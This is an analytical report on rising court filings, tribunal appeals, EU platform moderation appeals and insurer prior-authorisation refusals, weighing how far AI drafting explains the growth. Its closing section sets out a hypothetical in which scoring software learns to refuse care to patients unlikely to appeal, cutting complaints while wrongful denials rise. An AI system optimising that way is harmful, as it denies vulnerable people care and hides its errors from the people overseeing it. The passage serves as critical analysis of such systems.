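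Immigration cases nearly quadrupled because people detained by the government petitioned for release during a surge in enforcement. Zhang and colleagues attribute this growth to policy, not technology. By their counts, immigration cases make up about an eighth of the additional self-represented cases in 2025, and civil rights cases make up about three-fifths.

### More paper in each case

Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, the court's log of every motion, response, order and hearing in a case. In the 54 districts with full logs, a self-represented case used to generate 16.9 entries in its first 180 days, but by the second quarter of 2025 it generated 23.3. Because there were also many more such cases, the entries per court rose by 158%. Entries in cases with lawyers increased too, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case.

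Yet cases did not take longer. The share that ended within 180 days stayed within its normal pre-pandemic range. According to the queueing model, courts close to full capacity should have slowed sharply under that much extra work. Either the judges had time to spare or they and their staff now spend less time on each entry, but docket counts can't show which.

Shah and Levy ran 200 random complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. The 18% is not an estimate of how many self-represented litigants use AI, because the sample also includes complaints by lawyers and comes from a public archive with too few complaints by self-represented people.

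Cohen-Sasson studied 12,842 civil rights and other statutory complaints, all filed by self-represented plaintiffs. He scored each one on how uniform its sentences were, how often it used words typical of AI prose and how varied its vocabulary was. Some people have always written like AI, so he took the share of complaints that scored above a threshold and subtracted the share that did so before ChatGPT. The increase was 13.9 percentage points for complaints in free prose and 4.3 for those on court forms, where there is less room for AI prose to show.

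The flagged complaints looked more professional, with about six legal citations per thousand words compared with 4.4 in the others. But courts dismissed them more often, and 47.8% of the cases ended before the defendant had answered, against 39.0% of the rest. Few cases in either group reached a judgment, and the plaintiffs' win rates did not differ significantly. These results cover only finished cases, so quick dismissals are over-represented among recent filings.

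### Hard times, politics and doubtful detectors

Georgetown Law's reply to Shah and Levy argues that they blamed AI too quickly. Its main alternative explanation is economic distress. US household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer.

But the growth came from plaintiffs, not from people being sued. In Shah and Levy's figures, cases with only a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Hard times could still produce plaintiffs, such as people who lose a job or dispute a foreclosure. Cohen-Sasson's data on fee waivers, which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, allow a partial test. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with his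 filing counts, that implies that cases with a waiver grew by about 31% and cases without one by about 72%. Poorer litigants did file more cases, but they account for only about a quarter of the growth.

Georgetown Law also points to the last recession, when, by its reading of the data, the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012. Zhang and colleagues found that the share never exceeded 12.1% between 2005 and 2022 across 89 districts, excluding one with an enormous mass lawsuit. The two counts apparently cover different cases, but the recession had little visible effect in the cleaner Zhang data.

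Its political argument is stronger. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions by October 2025, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation. When agencies stop suing on people's behalf, more people may have to sue for themselves, and the largest growth was in civil rights. The enforcement cuts can't explain how the rise began, because the self-represented share had reached 14.5% by September 2024, four months before the administration changed. They could explain part of the later rise, since more than half of the increase in the number of self-represented cases came in fiscal 2025, as did most of Zhang and colleagues' estimated effect.

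Zhang and colleagues' counts imply that self-represented civil rights cases roughly doubled between the 2010–2022 average and 2025, while those brought with a lawyer grew by about 13%. If the retreat of enforcement alone explained the increase, cases with lawyers would probably have grown more than that, unless the new plaintiffs were mostly people no lawyer would take on.

AI drafting has increased, despite doubts about the detector. Georgetown Law notes that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy did not cover legal text, that detectors wrongly flag the writing of non-native English speakers, and that they often miss paraphrased AI text. (It also wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as the work of self-represented litigants.) But non-native speakers and stiff legal prose are not new, so false alarms should have appeared before 2023 as well, and the detector flagged only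 one of 800 older complaints. Missed AI text would make the true figure higher. Cohen-Sasson, using a quite different method, also found a rise that followed ChatGPT's growing use. However, finding AI text in a complaint does not show that its author filed only because AI was available.

Georgetown Law's last objection is that Shah and Levy call the new cases a burden, even though self-represented parties now lose less often on their figures. Among cases that ended within 180 days, outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, while settlements rose from 20% to 23%, dismissals rose from 60% to 63%, and wins stayed below 1%. Half of the fall in losses was therefore matched by a rise in dismissals, which are also unwelcome. But settlements more than doubled, from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and many of those litigants presumably got something they would not otherwise have had.

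The economic model predicts that cheaper filing will bring in weaker cases. The overall results barely show this, although the AI-flagged complaints do look weaker than the others. Both findings can be true if flagged complaints are still a minority, or if AI helps people with decent cases in ways that don't show in the writing.

### Appeals against the state in Britain

British tribunals mainly hear appeals against decisions by government bodies, whereas most federal lawsuits are new disputes. The tribunals' backlog is at a record high, with nearly 330,000 open appeals in early 2026, double the level before the pandemic, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a London research institute.

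AI did not start this. Rizzotti and Tomlinson (2026), in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, date the rapid increase to 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. They divide the possible causes of a rise in appeals into three groups, which amount to a simple product:

appeals = requests × share refused × share of refusals appealed.

Appeals may rise because people make more requests to the state, officials refuse a larger share of them, or people who are refused appeal more often. If requests rise by 50% and the appeal rate rises by 20%, appeals rise by 80% even if the refusal rate stays the same.

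There were 4.3 times as many appeals over support for children with special educational needs in early 2026 as five years earlier, and 2.7 times as many immigration and asylum appeals. More than half of each increase came from more initial requests. The Home Office, which decides asylum claims, was also working through its backlog faster, so it issued more decisions that people could appeal.

This limits AI's part in the growth but doesn't rule it out. A parent can use a chatbot to request an assessment of her child's needs as easily as to appeal against a refusal, so AI may also be behind some of the growth in requests.

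Rizzotti and Tomlinson also estimate that the backlogs would not have grown since 2021–22 if capacity had been about 13% higher for benefit appeals, 21% higher for special educational needs and 35% higher for immigration. The first two gaps are modest, but a small shortfall is enough to build a long queue when a tribunal is near full capacity.

Benefit appeals were fairly stable until autumn 2025, then rose to 46,000 in April to June 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Appeals over Disability Living Allowance nearly tripled. Immigration appeals fell by 21% over the same year, although a chatbot can draft those too. A general drop in the effort of writing an appeal can't explain both changes, so factors specific to each system must have contributed, whether or not AI did too.

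Claimants won 60% of the benefit appeals that the tribunal decided at a hearing, the same as a year before. But the cases the tribunal closed that quarter were 37 weeks old on average, so many of them predate the surge. The overturn rate won't show whether the newer appeals are as good as the old ones until more of them have reached a hearing.

### Judges who are sure and judges who are not

British employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers, received 14,000 individual claims in the same quarter, up 28%, and 70,000 were waiting at the end of June. *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* (Dino, 2026) links new guidance for the tribunals to the use of AI. The judges, however, describe the evidence that AI is making claims more complex as anecdotal, according to *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports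 Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The backlog would have grown even without the latest rise in claims. The official percentages imply that about 10,900 claims arrived in the same quarter of 2025 and the tribunals closed about 6,500, a shortfall of about 4,400. In the 2026 quarter they closed only 6,100. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘National disgrace’* (2026) reports that the tribunals have funding for 1,000 fewer sitting days this year than two years ago, and that the government expects a new employment law to bring in nearly 7,000 more cases a year.

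The English courts that review the lawfulness of government decisions have also become busier. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, count 2,953 applications in 2024, 3,647 in 2025 and 2,630 in the first half of 2026. Mr Justice Chamberlain, who heads the court that hears most of them, told its users in June that he suspected litigants without lawyers were using AI to help file claims. Guy and Tomlinson think it would be striking if he were right, because they would expect AI to affect free complaint systems first.

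Local Government Lawyer reported that immigration claims grew by 26% in 2025 and other civil claims by 25%. The other civil claims, which include benefits, housing and planning, have since grown faster, and in early 2026 people were filing them at about one and a half times the 2025 rate. Counts by subject don't show who had a lawyer, so they can't confirm the judge's suspicion. Guy and Tomlinson also note that the increase looks less dramatic compared with the mid-2010s, when caseloads were higher.

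Justice Adam Hatcher, the president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, is much more confident. The commission used to receive a little over 30,000 cases a year. It received about 40,000 in 2023–24 and 44,000 in 2024–25, and expected 50,000 to 55,000 in 2025–26. Tomlinson and Meers quote him as saying that "the only reasonable inference" is that AI is the main cause of the increase.

The first of those jumps, which added a third to the caseload by June 2024, may have come too early for AI to be the cause. Pangram flagged only 1.0% of US federal complaints from 2023 and 3.5% of those from 2024. Unless Australian workers took up chatbots much earlier than American litigants and lawyers, AI is a more convincing explanation for the later growth than for the first jump. The German social courts that blame AI for their own surge can also point to very long, oddly written letters. These letters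 are good evidence that claimants use chatbots, but they don't show how many would have given up without one.

The evidence is thinner still for complaints bodies. Ten of Schmitz and colleagues' cases involve regulatory complaints, and Guy and Tomlinson report that caseloads are rising at Britain's public-sector ombudsmen much as they are at the tribunals. An ombudsman usually charges nothing and accepts an ordinary letter, so AI would save people less effort there than in a federal court. But a free-text form with no fee does little to limit extra complaints once people find them easy to write.

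### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Nobody has measured how many cases exist only because of AI, but Cohen-Sasson's figures allow a rough calculation for US federal courts. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so about 35 of every 100 later cases represent the increase. In his sample of complaints, which includes those on court forms, about 10 of every 100 later ones show AI drafting beyond the pre-ChatGPT baseline. Even if none of those plaintiffs would have sued without AI, visible AI drafting would account for only a little over a quarter of the increase.

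The true share could be well above that, because a chatbot can tell someone that she has a legal claim, explain where to file it and help her with the form without any of its text appearing in the complaint. It could also be lower, because some people who used AI would have sued anyway. The calculation is rougher still because the sample covers two types of case, while the growth figure covers all of them.

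AI is probably a major cause of the increase in self-represented federal filings, though the evidence is indirect. The growth started after chatbots became widely available and sped up as more people used them. It came from plaintiffs, mostly in cases where drafting is the main obstacle, and in all but six states self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the highest total of any year before ChatGPT. No single rival explanation fits all of this. However, 2025, when filings rose fastest, was also the year in which federal agencies stepped back and immigration detention surged, and no study has separated the effects of these changes from those of AI.

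In Britain, AI can't be responsible for the growth between 2021 and late 2022, and rising demand for support and asylum explains much of the later growth. AI is more likely to explain the sudden increase in benefit appeals since autumn 2025. To test this, the Ministry of Justice would have to check whether more people are claiming, whether officials are refusing a larger share of claims, or whether a larger share of refusals now leads to appeals. Only the last would suggest that appealing has become easier, and someone would still have to ask the appellants whether they had used AI.

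## What do platform appeal figures show?

Large online platforms decide millions of appeals over removed posts and closed accounts, compared with the tens of thousands of benefit appeals that British tribunals decide. EU law requires the platforms to publish the results. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million moderation decisions in about two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them. That 30% is not an error rate, and some of the other published figures don't measure what they appear to measure.

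### From a removed post to an outside ruling

When a platform removes a user's post, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to send the user a *statement of reasons*. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that this statement must be clear and specific, and must cite the law or the term of service that the post broke. The German civil rights group GFF argues in a complaint about YouTube that users often can't tell from these statements what they did wrong, which leaves them little to argue against.

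Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to complain to a platform about a moderation decision, free of charge, and the platform cannot use software alone to decide the complaint. Users can also complain when a platform refuses to remove something they reported.

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine such bodies in eight countries. Platforms cover the costs and users normally pay nothing, although Hungary's body charges them a nominal fee. Users don't have to complain to the platform first, though Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* suggests they may wish to. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its ruling.

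Article 23 requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing their complaints for a reasonable time. Google's *Misuse Policy* covers its forms for legal removal requests and related appeals. Its examples of misuse include reopening a closed request without new evidence, sending large numbers of unchecked requests for clients, and using an alias to get round a suspension. Google usually sends a warning, then for six months closes the person's requests without assessing them. People who send some valid requests can still lose access if enough of their other requests are bad.

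### Forty-five million complaints in six months

Platforms used to report all this in different formats and over different periods. The first reports on a common template cover the second half of 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* (2026) adds up the reports of the very large platforms and finds that they fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million internal complaints they decided, or 39.1%. The rate varies enormously between services:

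| Service | Internal complaints, July–December 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | not reported |

The 39.1% leaves out Google Search, which reported no outcomes. If all of Google Search's complaints were counted as unsuccessful, the rate would drop to about 28%. The Commission's 30% covers a longer period, and the Commission did not explain in its announcement how it treats complaints with no reported outcome. The gap between 30% and 39% is therefore not good evidence that platforms are reversing more decisions than before.

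YouTube's reversal rate also changed suddenly. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, separates complaints about advertisements on YouTube from all others. YouTube reversed its decision in 36% of the advertising complaints it decided and 56% of the others, or 40% overall. In the second half of the year, the number of complaints more than tripled and the reversal rate fell to 9.6%. YouTube made about 670,000 reversals in that period, compared with 870,000 in the first half.

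On these numbers, nearly all the additional complaints failed. A surge of repeated appeals from advertisers with little chance of success could explain this, but so could a change in how Google counts complaints, because the reporting template was new. Neither explanation requires AI, and the reports do not record whether anyone used it. Most platforms published their reports for the first half of 2026 in August, using the same template, so the figures can be compared directly for the first time.

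### YouTube's 1.5 million suspensions

The same reports appear to show platforms cracking down on people who appeal too much. Maynard counts 1,654,304 suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube reported 1,516,915. He found only 438 suspensions for junk reports about other users' content, and concludes that platforms suspend far more people for junk appeals.

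*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (European Commission, 2024) sets the template, which includes the number of suspensions imposed under Article 23. When a suspension applies to complaints, the platform stops processing a particular person's complaints for a period but does not close their account.

YouTube's number probably doesn't count people either. In its report for the first half of 2025, Google gave no number of suspended YouTube users because, it wrote, YouTube does not restrict users' ability to submit complaints. It did report 114,362 suspended appeals under "Ads on YouTube". Where a platform gives no total for a service, Maynard's totals combine the service's advertising figures with its other figures. The 1.5 million are therefore most likely advertisers' appeals that Google declined to process. A single advertiser could have sent hundreds of them.

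This is an inference from the earlier report, and Google may have changed its practice when it moved to the new template. If the inference is right, the comparison between junk appeals and junk reports mixes counts of appeals with counts of people. The platforms other than YouTube reported about 137,000 suspensions for unfounded complaints, far fewer than the 827,144 they imposed on users who repeatedly posted manifestly illegal content.

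Some services do suspend people who appeal. Google Shopping reported suspending 40,355 users for unfounded complaints in the first half of 2025. In the same period, 73% of the complaints it decided led to a reversal. A service can therefore receive many unfounded appeals from some users even though most of the appeals it decides succeed.

### Rulings without the evidence

Very few disputes go to an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, handles many of these outside disputes. It started with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, the content review body that Meta created and funded (Tech Policy Press, 2025).

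Appeals Centre Europe first checks that a dispute is within its remit, then asks the platform for the post, or for the last post that led to an account's suspension, according to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may issue a *default decision*, which is a ruling for the user because the evidence is missing. When someone complains that a platform left a harmful post up, the centre can also view the post through the user's link.

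In those 12 months it upheld the platform's decision 1,193 times and overturned it 1,714 times after seeing the content. It issued 7,378 default decisions, 72% of the total. The table below uses its rounded figures to show which kinds of dispute led to defaults. The suspension row is partly an estimate, obtained by subtracting the other two rows from the totals.

| What the user challenged | Decisions | Share by default | Overturned when reviewed |
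|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful post left up | 3,200 | about a third | 63% |
| The removal of a post | 1,800 | about two-thirds | 52% |
| An account suspension | 5,200 | about 97% | 35% |

Defaults are rarest where the centre can find the evidence without the platform's help. The centre can use a link to view a post that is still online, but once an account is closed, usually only the platform can show what was on it. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspensions and reviewed the content in fewer than 150. Over 4,600 of these disputes were about Facebook and Instagram, and the centre got the content from Meta in fewer than 100.

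Some platforms told the centre that they could not find the post, even though the user had supplied the details that the centre and the platforms had agreed were enough. Others sent something other than the post, such as the user's profile biography. Eder and colleagues add that some platforms' internal systems make it hard to trace a moderation decision from start to finish, so not every missing file is a deliberate refusal, though the effect on the user is the same.

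YouTube sent the centre no content between November 2024 and August 2025, so the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. A YouTube spokesperson told Courthouse News (*EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals*, 2025) that the company withheld the content because the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. YouTube would hand over user data only under an agreement that protected users' privacy and complied with the GDPR.

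The objection has some merit, since a disputed video may contain personal data about people not involved in the dispute. But a contract could solve that problem, and the centre and YouTube have since signed a data-sharing agreement. YouTube has sent its first files, though it still maintains that comments on videos fall outside the DSA.

### Do platforms carry out the rulings?

A Romanian user challenged the suspension of a TikTok account for hate speech in March 2025. The centre received the post in May, found that it did not degrade anyone for belonging to a protected group, and recommended restoring it and removing the strike against the account. TikTok did both. This is how Article 21 should work, but nobody knows how often it does, because platforms don't consistently tell the centre how they responded to its rulings.

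The results the centre does have are poor. It sent platforms more than 1,000 rulings on disputes about hate speech from three civil society groups, but knows of only a handful that they carried out. Courthouse News reported that by August 2025, Meta had carried out about 100 of the centre's reversals and TikTok roughly half.

Google reported that it implemented 0% of the outside rulings against it in the first half of 2025, on every service it listed. There were only 66 such rulings, including one partial reversal. Google reviews each eligible dispute before the outside body rules, so it may have resolved some in the user's favor before a ruling. The 0% covers only disputes that reached a ruling, so it may overstate how many users got nothing.

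User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has more complete figures. Eder and colleagues report that platforms ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases in 2025. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. But this measure includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had to do nothing. By a stricter measure, complainants got the post restored or removed as they had asked in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta.

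Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-writers work for a company that sells moderation software, so both employers benefit if platforms take dispute settlement seriously. But the gap between TikTok and Meta is too wide to explain by how the figures are presented. A user's prospects depend mainly on which company made the decision, even under the same law and before the same body.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

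Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA provides to a "self-graded error rate". The relation between the two is simple to write down. Let a be the share of decisions that users appeal, v the overturn rate and u the share of unappealed decisions that are wrong. If the reviewer always gets it right, the error rate of all decisions is

e = a × v + (1 − a) × u.

Appeal figures can show how often users appeal and how often they succeed, but not how many unappealed actions were wrong. When few people appeal, the overall error rate depends almost entirely on those unappealed actions. Google reported that in the first half of 2025 users appealed fewer than 0.07% of Google Shopping's automated moderation actions, and that 71% of the closed appeals succeeded. Multiplying the two gives confirmed errors in fewer than 0.05% of all actions. If every unappealed action was correct, the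 overall error rate is also below 0.05%. If one in ten was wrong, the error rate is about 10%, although the overturn rate is still 71%.

People who appeal differ from those who don't. A merchant who loses sales every day has a strong reason to contest a removed listing, while someone who loses a joke from three years ago may not bother. At the Appeals Centre, organisations that monitor hate speech select and submit posts in large numbers. Nearly half of the centre's reviewed decisions (about 1,430 of 2,907) concern hate speech that platforms left up, and the centre overturned 70% of those. That rate reflects the posts that specialists chose to report much more than the average post that a platform leaves online.

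The mix of cases that reach a full review also affects the overall rate. Suspensions made up 44% of the centre's eligible disputes but less than 5% of its reviewed decisions. If the reviewed decisions had the same mix as the eligible disputes, the rates in the table above would average about 49%, rather than the 59% the centre reports. This adjustment assumes that the suspension cases platforms handed over were typical, but a platform might find it easier, or more attractive, to produce the file when it expects to win.

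Escalation to an external body filters the cases a second time. If a platform corrects its obvious mistakes internally, mostly difficult cases will reach the external body, which may overturn only a modest share of them. If the internal review is nominal, obvious mistakes will get through and the external body will overturn a larger share. A high external overturn rate can therefore be evidence about the internal reviewers without being much evidence about the original decisions. But users can also skip the internal stage, so the internal and external rates don't describe one group of people going through both reviews.

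Counting defaults can raise the rate much further. The centre ruled against the platform in 59% of the cases it reviewed, but in 88% of all its decisions when defaults are counted as wins for the user. At User Rights, 84.4% of concluded proceedings went against the platform, compared with 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. User Rights decided 66% of disputes over restricted content that the platform should have supplied on the basis of missing information, and nearly all of those decisions favoured the user.

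Maynard found that outside bodies ruled against platforms in 85.5% of the disputes they decided in the second half of 2025. He suggests that stronger cases may have reached that stage, or that the platforms' internal reviews may be too generous to the platforms. Default rulings, which are made without evidence, probably also explain much of the figure. The reporting template has a row for reversed decisions but none for defaults, so a platform may report default and reasoned rulings in the same row. Google's earlier report counted only rulings on the merits, so companies may not all treat defaults alike.

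The Commission gives a much lower figure, 52%, for closed disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. The Appeals Centre only began accepting disputes over suspensions that June, and nearly all of those disputes later ended in default, so the higher figure for the second half of the year does not necessarily mean that moderation got worse.

Even within one company, counting rules change the result. In the first half of 2025, Tumblr's owner, Automattic, approved 3,255 appeals from Tumblr users, rejected 2,960 and classed another 1,441 as duplicates. The success rate is 43% with the duplicates and 52% without them. AI makes it easier to send the same appeal several times, so a platform that counts duplicates could report a falling success rate even if its decisions hadn't improved.

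A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless. Google may reverse a decision because the appellant supplied new information. Most of YouTube's reversals outside advertising in the first half of 2025 concerned limits on earning money from a video, which leave the creator without that income until the reversal. Google calls these reversals an expected outcome of a system meant to protect users, creators and advertisers. This resembles the trade-off in Shavell's model, where a good appeals process lets the decision-maker spend less on getting the first decision right.

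YouTube estimates how often people watch videos that break its rules by having reviewers check a random sample of video views. The estimate for the second quarter of 2025 was 0.14–0.15% of views. A similar sample of removed videos would show how often YouTube removes videos that didn't break its rules. The template also requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated systems. This is closer to an error rate than the overturn rate is, but each platform chooses how to measure it. Very large platforms must also undergo an independent audit every year.

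### Winning by default

A platform that has closed an account usually holds the only full record of what was on it. If the reviewer upheld every decision it could not check, the platform could win each case by sending nothing. Under a default decision, the reviewer instead rules against the platform when it doesn't provide the evidence, so the user doesn't have to prove the contents of a post she can no longer see.

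But a non-binding ruling is a weak penalty for withholding a post. A platform that sends the post to the dispute body spends staff time finding it and risks a reasoned finding that it was wrong. If the platform stays silent, it loses the case and pays the body's fee, but it can leave the account closed. The user then gets a letter saying she has won. The Appeals Centre hears every week from people frustrated by this.

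A default is also worth less to the user than a reasoned decision. Eder and colleagues point out that good reasons in her favour may encourage her to go to court, and good reasons against her may save her the expense. Good reasons can also help a platform find a rule that its moderators or software keep misapplying. A default provides no such reasons, because nobody has examined the post.

Making default decisions binding would help wrongly suspended users, but it would also reward people who filed in bulk without a case. Suppose, as in the earlier benefit example, that winning is worth $500 and filing costs $5. A scammer whose account the platform rightly closed would probably lose a proper review, but if 97% of suspension disputes end in default and platforms honour those rulings, his appeal is worth about $485. Even if platforms honoured only one default in 50, it would be worth $9.70,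 nearly twice the filing cost.

Each additional dispute would then give the platform another file to find within 30 days, so a flood of disputes would cause more missed deadlines and let more weak appeals succeed by default. A scam network with thousands of closed accounts could win appeals without persuading a reviewer, simply by filing faster than the platform could answer. The platform would also pay the dispute body's fees, unless the body found that the user had manifestly acted in bad faith.

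There is no good evidence that anyone is exploiting defaults in this way yet, probably because so few of the rulings have any effect. The centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but in between it had started accepting disputes about Instagram, account suspensions, and fraud and scams. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) warns that bad actors increasingly use AI to exploit both the DSA and the US system for copyright takedowns. That is a reason to expect attempts, but not evidence about defaults at dispute bodies.

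The bulk filers the centre describes had strong cases. It overturned the platform's decision in 68% of the disputes it reviewed from the three civil society groups, and in 84% of those from one of them, the Slovak group digiQ. In March 2026 another non-profit, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. The centre had reviewed 20 of these by the time of its report and overturned Meta's decision in all 20. A rule that treated every large batch as abuse would have excluded some of the most accurate complaints the centre received.

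A better design would separate the penalty for withholding evidence from the decision on whether to restore the user's account. The dispute body could first check that the appellant held the account and had given enough detail to find the post. If the platform still sent nothing, a regulator could order it to produce the record and fine it for refusing. This would give the platform a reason to respond, and a scammer would gain little if the platform failed to respond. An honest user would still have to wait for the record, so she might need temporary access to her account or its contents, at least where restoring access posed little danger to others.

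## How can the decision-maker's system keep its errors from being corrected?

A health insurer can leave most of its mistakes in place even when patients' doctors keep their own records, because it only has to review the refusals that somebody appeals. In the United States few patients appeal, though in some programmes most patients who appeal win.

The most complete figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare, the public health cover mainly for people aged 65 and over. The government pays these insurers a set amount per member, so they make more money when they spend less on care. Almost every member needs *prior authorisation* for some treatments, which means the insurer must agree to pay before treatment begins.

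### Four million refusals

Insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. Appeals therefore changed about 380,000 decisions, while some 3.6 million refusals were not appealed.

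The overturn rate for 2025 looks much lower, at 67%, but KFF had to calculate it differently. For 2024, it used counts that all the insurers had filed with the federal regulator. For 2025, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) uses percentages from the websites of the six largest insurers, which cover 69% of members. Those percentages leave out appeals over urgent requests. The insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so KFF weighted each insurer's percentage by its membership.

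Weighting by membership gives a lot of influence to insurers whose members rarely appeal. Kaiser Permanente overturned only 40% of appealed refusals in 2025. The 2024 figures suggest that it gets roughly one appeal per 1,000 members, compared with about 14 across all insurers. Kaiser barely affects a count of appeals, but the 2025 average weights it by its full membership. The drop from 80.7% to 67% therefore doesn't show that insurers became less willing to reverse their refusals.

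As with platforms, neither figure is the error rate of all decisions, and some reversals happen only because the first request lacked a document. There is a more direct estimate for 2019. Ziegler, in *AI-Generated Denials*, reports that the inspector general of the federal health department had physicians re-examine refused requests, and estimated that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. Patients appealed 7.5% of refusals that year. If x is the share of appealed refusals that were wrong and u the share of unappealed ones, then

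0.13 = 0.075x + 0.925u.

If four in five of the appealed refusals were wrong, as the overturn rate suggests, then u, the error rate among unappealed refusals, is about 7.6%. The estimate is rough, because the 13% and the 7.5% come from different sets of cases. But it shows how the overturn rate can be 80% while the error rate among unappealed refusals is far lower. Even at 7.6%, about 275,000 of the 3.6 million unappealed refusals in 2024 would have been wrong.

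Refusals look much worse for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short stays for nursing and therapy, usually after time in hospital. The same inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) reports that 19 insurers refused 12% of requests for admission in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of those refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the ones appealed. UnitedHealthcare, the largest insurer, reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals, as two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) pointed out in a letter to the company.

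Patients who lose the insurer's own review can often appeal to an outside reviewer. Researchers studied about 51,000 such appeals in New York and found that the number of appeals grew and the overturn rate rose from 38% in 2019 to almost 53% in 2025, the trade publication Healthcare Dive reports. In Shavell's model, cheaper filing brings in weaker cases and lowers the overturn rate, so cheaper filing alone can't explain the rise. Insurers may have refused more valid claims or corrected fewer mistakes internally, or patients may have sent better evidence, perhaps with help from AI. The study can't separate these causes because it covers only one state and doesn't include every refusal there. Overturn rates also varied by insurer, from about 36% to 85%.

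### How software could learn whom to refuse

A high overturn rate costs an insurer little when few patients appeal. An average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care*. Suppose a private insurer pays about the same. If patients appeal 18% of refusals and win 95% of those appeals, the insurer reverses only about 17% of its refusals. The average refusal then saves it about $13,300, even if every refusal was wrong. The real saving is smaller, because the insurer may pay for care at home instead, or for another hospital stay if the patient gets worse.

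Now suppose some patients are more likely to appeal than others. Let S be the cost of the care, a the patient's chance of appealing and v the chance that an appeal succeeds. Let c be the cost that the insurer attaches to each appeal, including staff time and damage to its complaint figures. The expected gain from refusing a patient is

gain = S(1 − av) − ca.

Imagine two groups of 1,000 patients, all of whom need the stay and qualify for it. In the first group, each patient has a relative who handles their paperwork, and half would appeal a refusal. Patients in the second group have nobody to do this, and only 5% would appeal. The managers want few complaints, so they score the software as if each appeal cost $20,000. With S at $16,000 and v at 0.95, refusing a patient lowers the score by an average of $1,600 in the first group and raises it by an average of $14,240 in the second. Software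 that maximises its score would therefore approve everyone in the first group and refuse everyone in the second.

Those 1,000 wrongful refusals would lead to 50 appeals, compared with 275 if the software had spread the refusals evenly over both groups. The managers would see appeals fall by 82%, even though more patients would end up without care, about 950 instead of 740.

The software could learn the pattern from past savings and complaints, without being told to look for isolated people, if its data include anything that correlates with appealing, such as language, postcode or having an emergency contact. Managers could produce the same pattern without any learning software, by trying several versions and keeping one with high savings and few complaints. They might even have introduced the penalty for appeals to protect patients, though it protects only those who would appeal.

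### What investigators have found

UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of its reviews. Ziegler notes that a company committee approved an automated model after hearing that it had increased refusals in tests. According to the minutes, refusals increased because the new process found evidence against coverage that the original reviewers had missed. The timing alone can't show whether the extra refusals were wrong.

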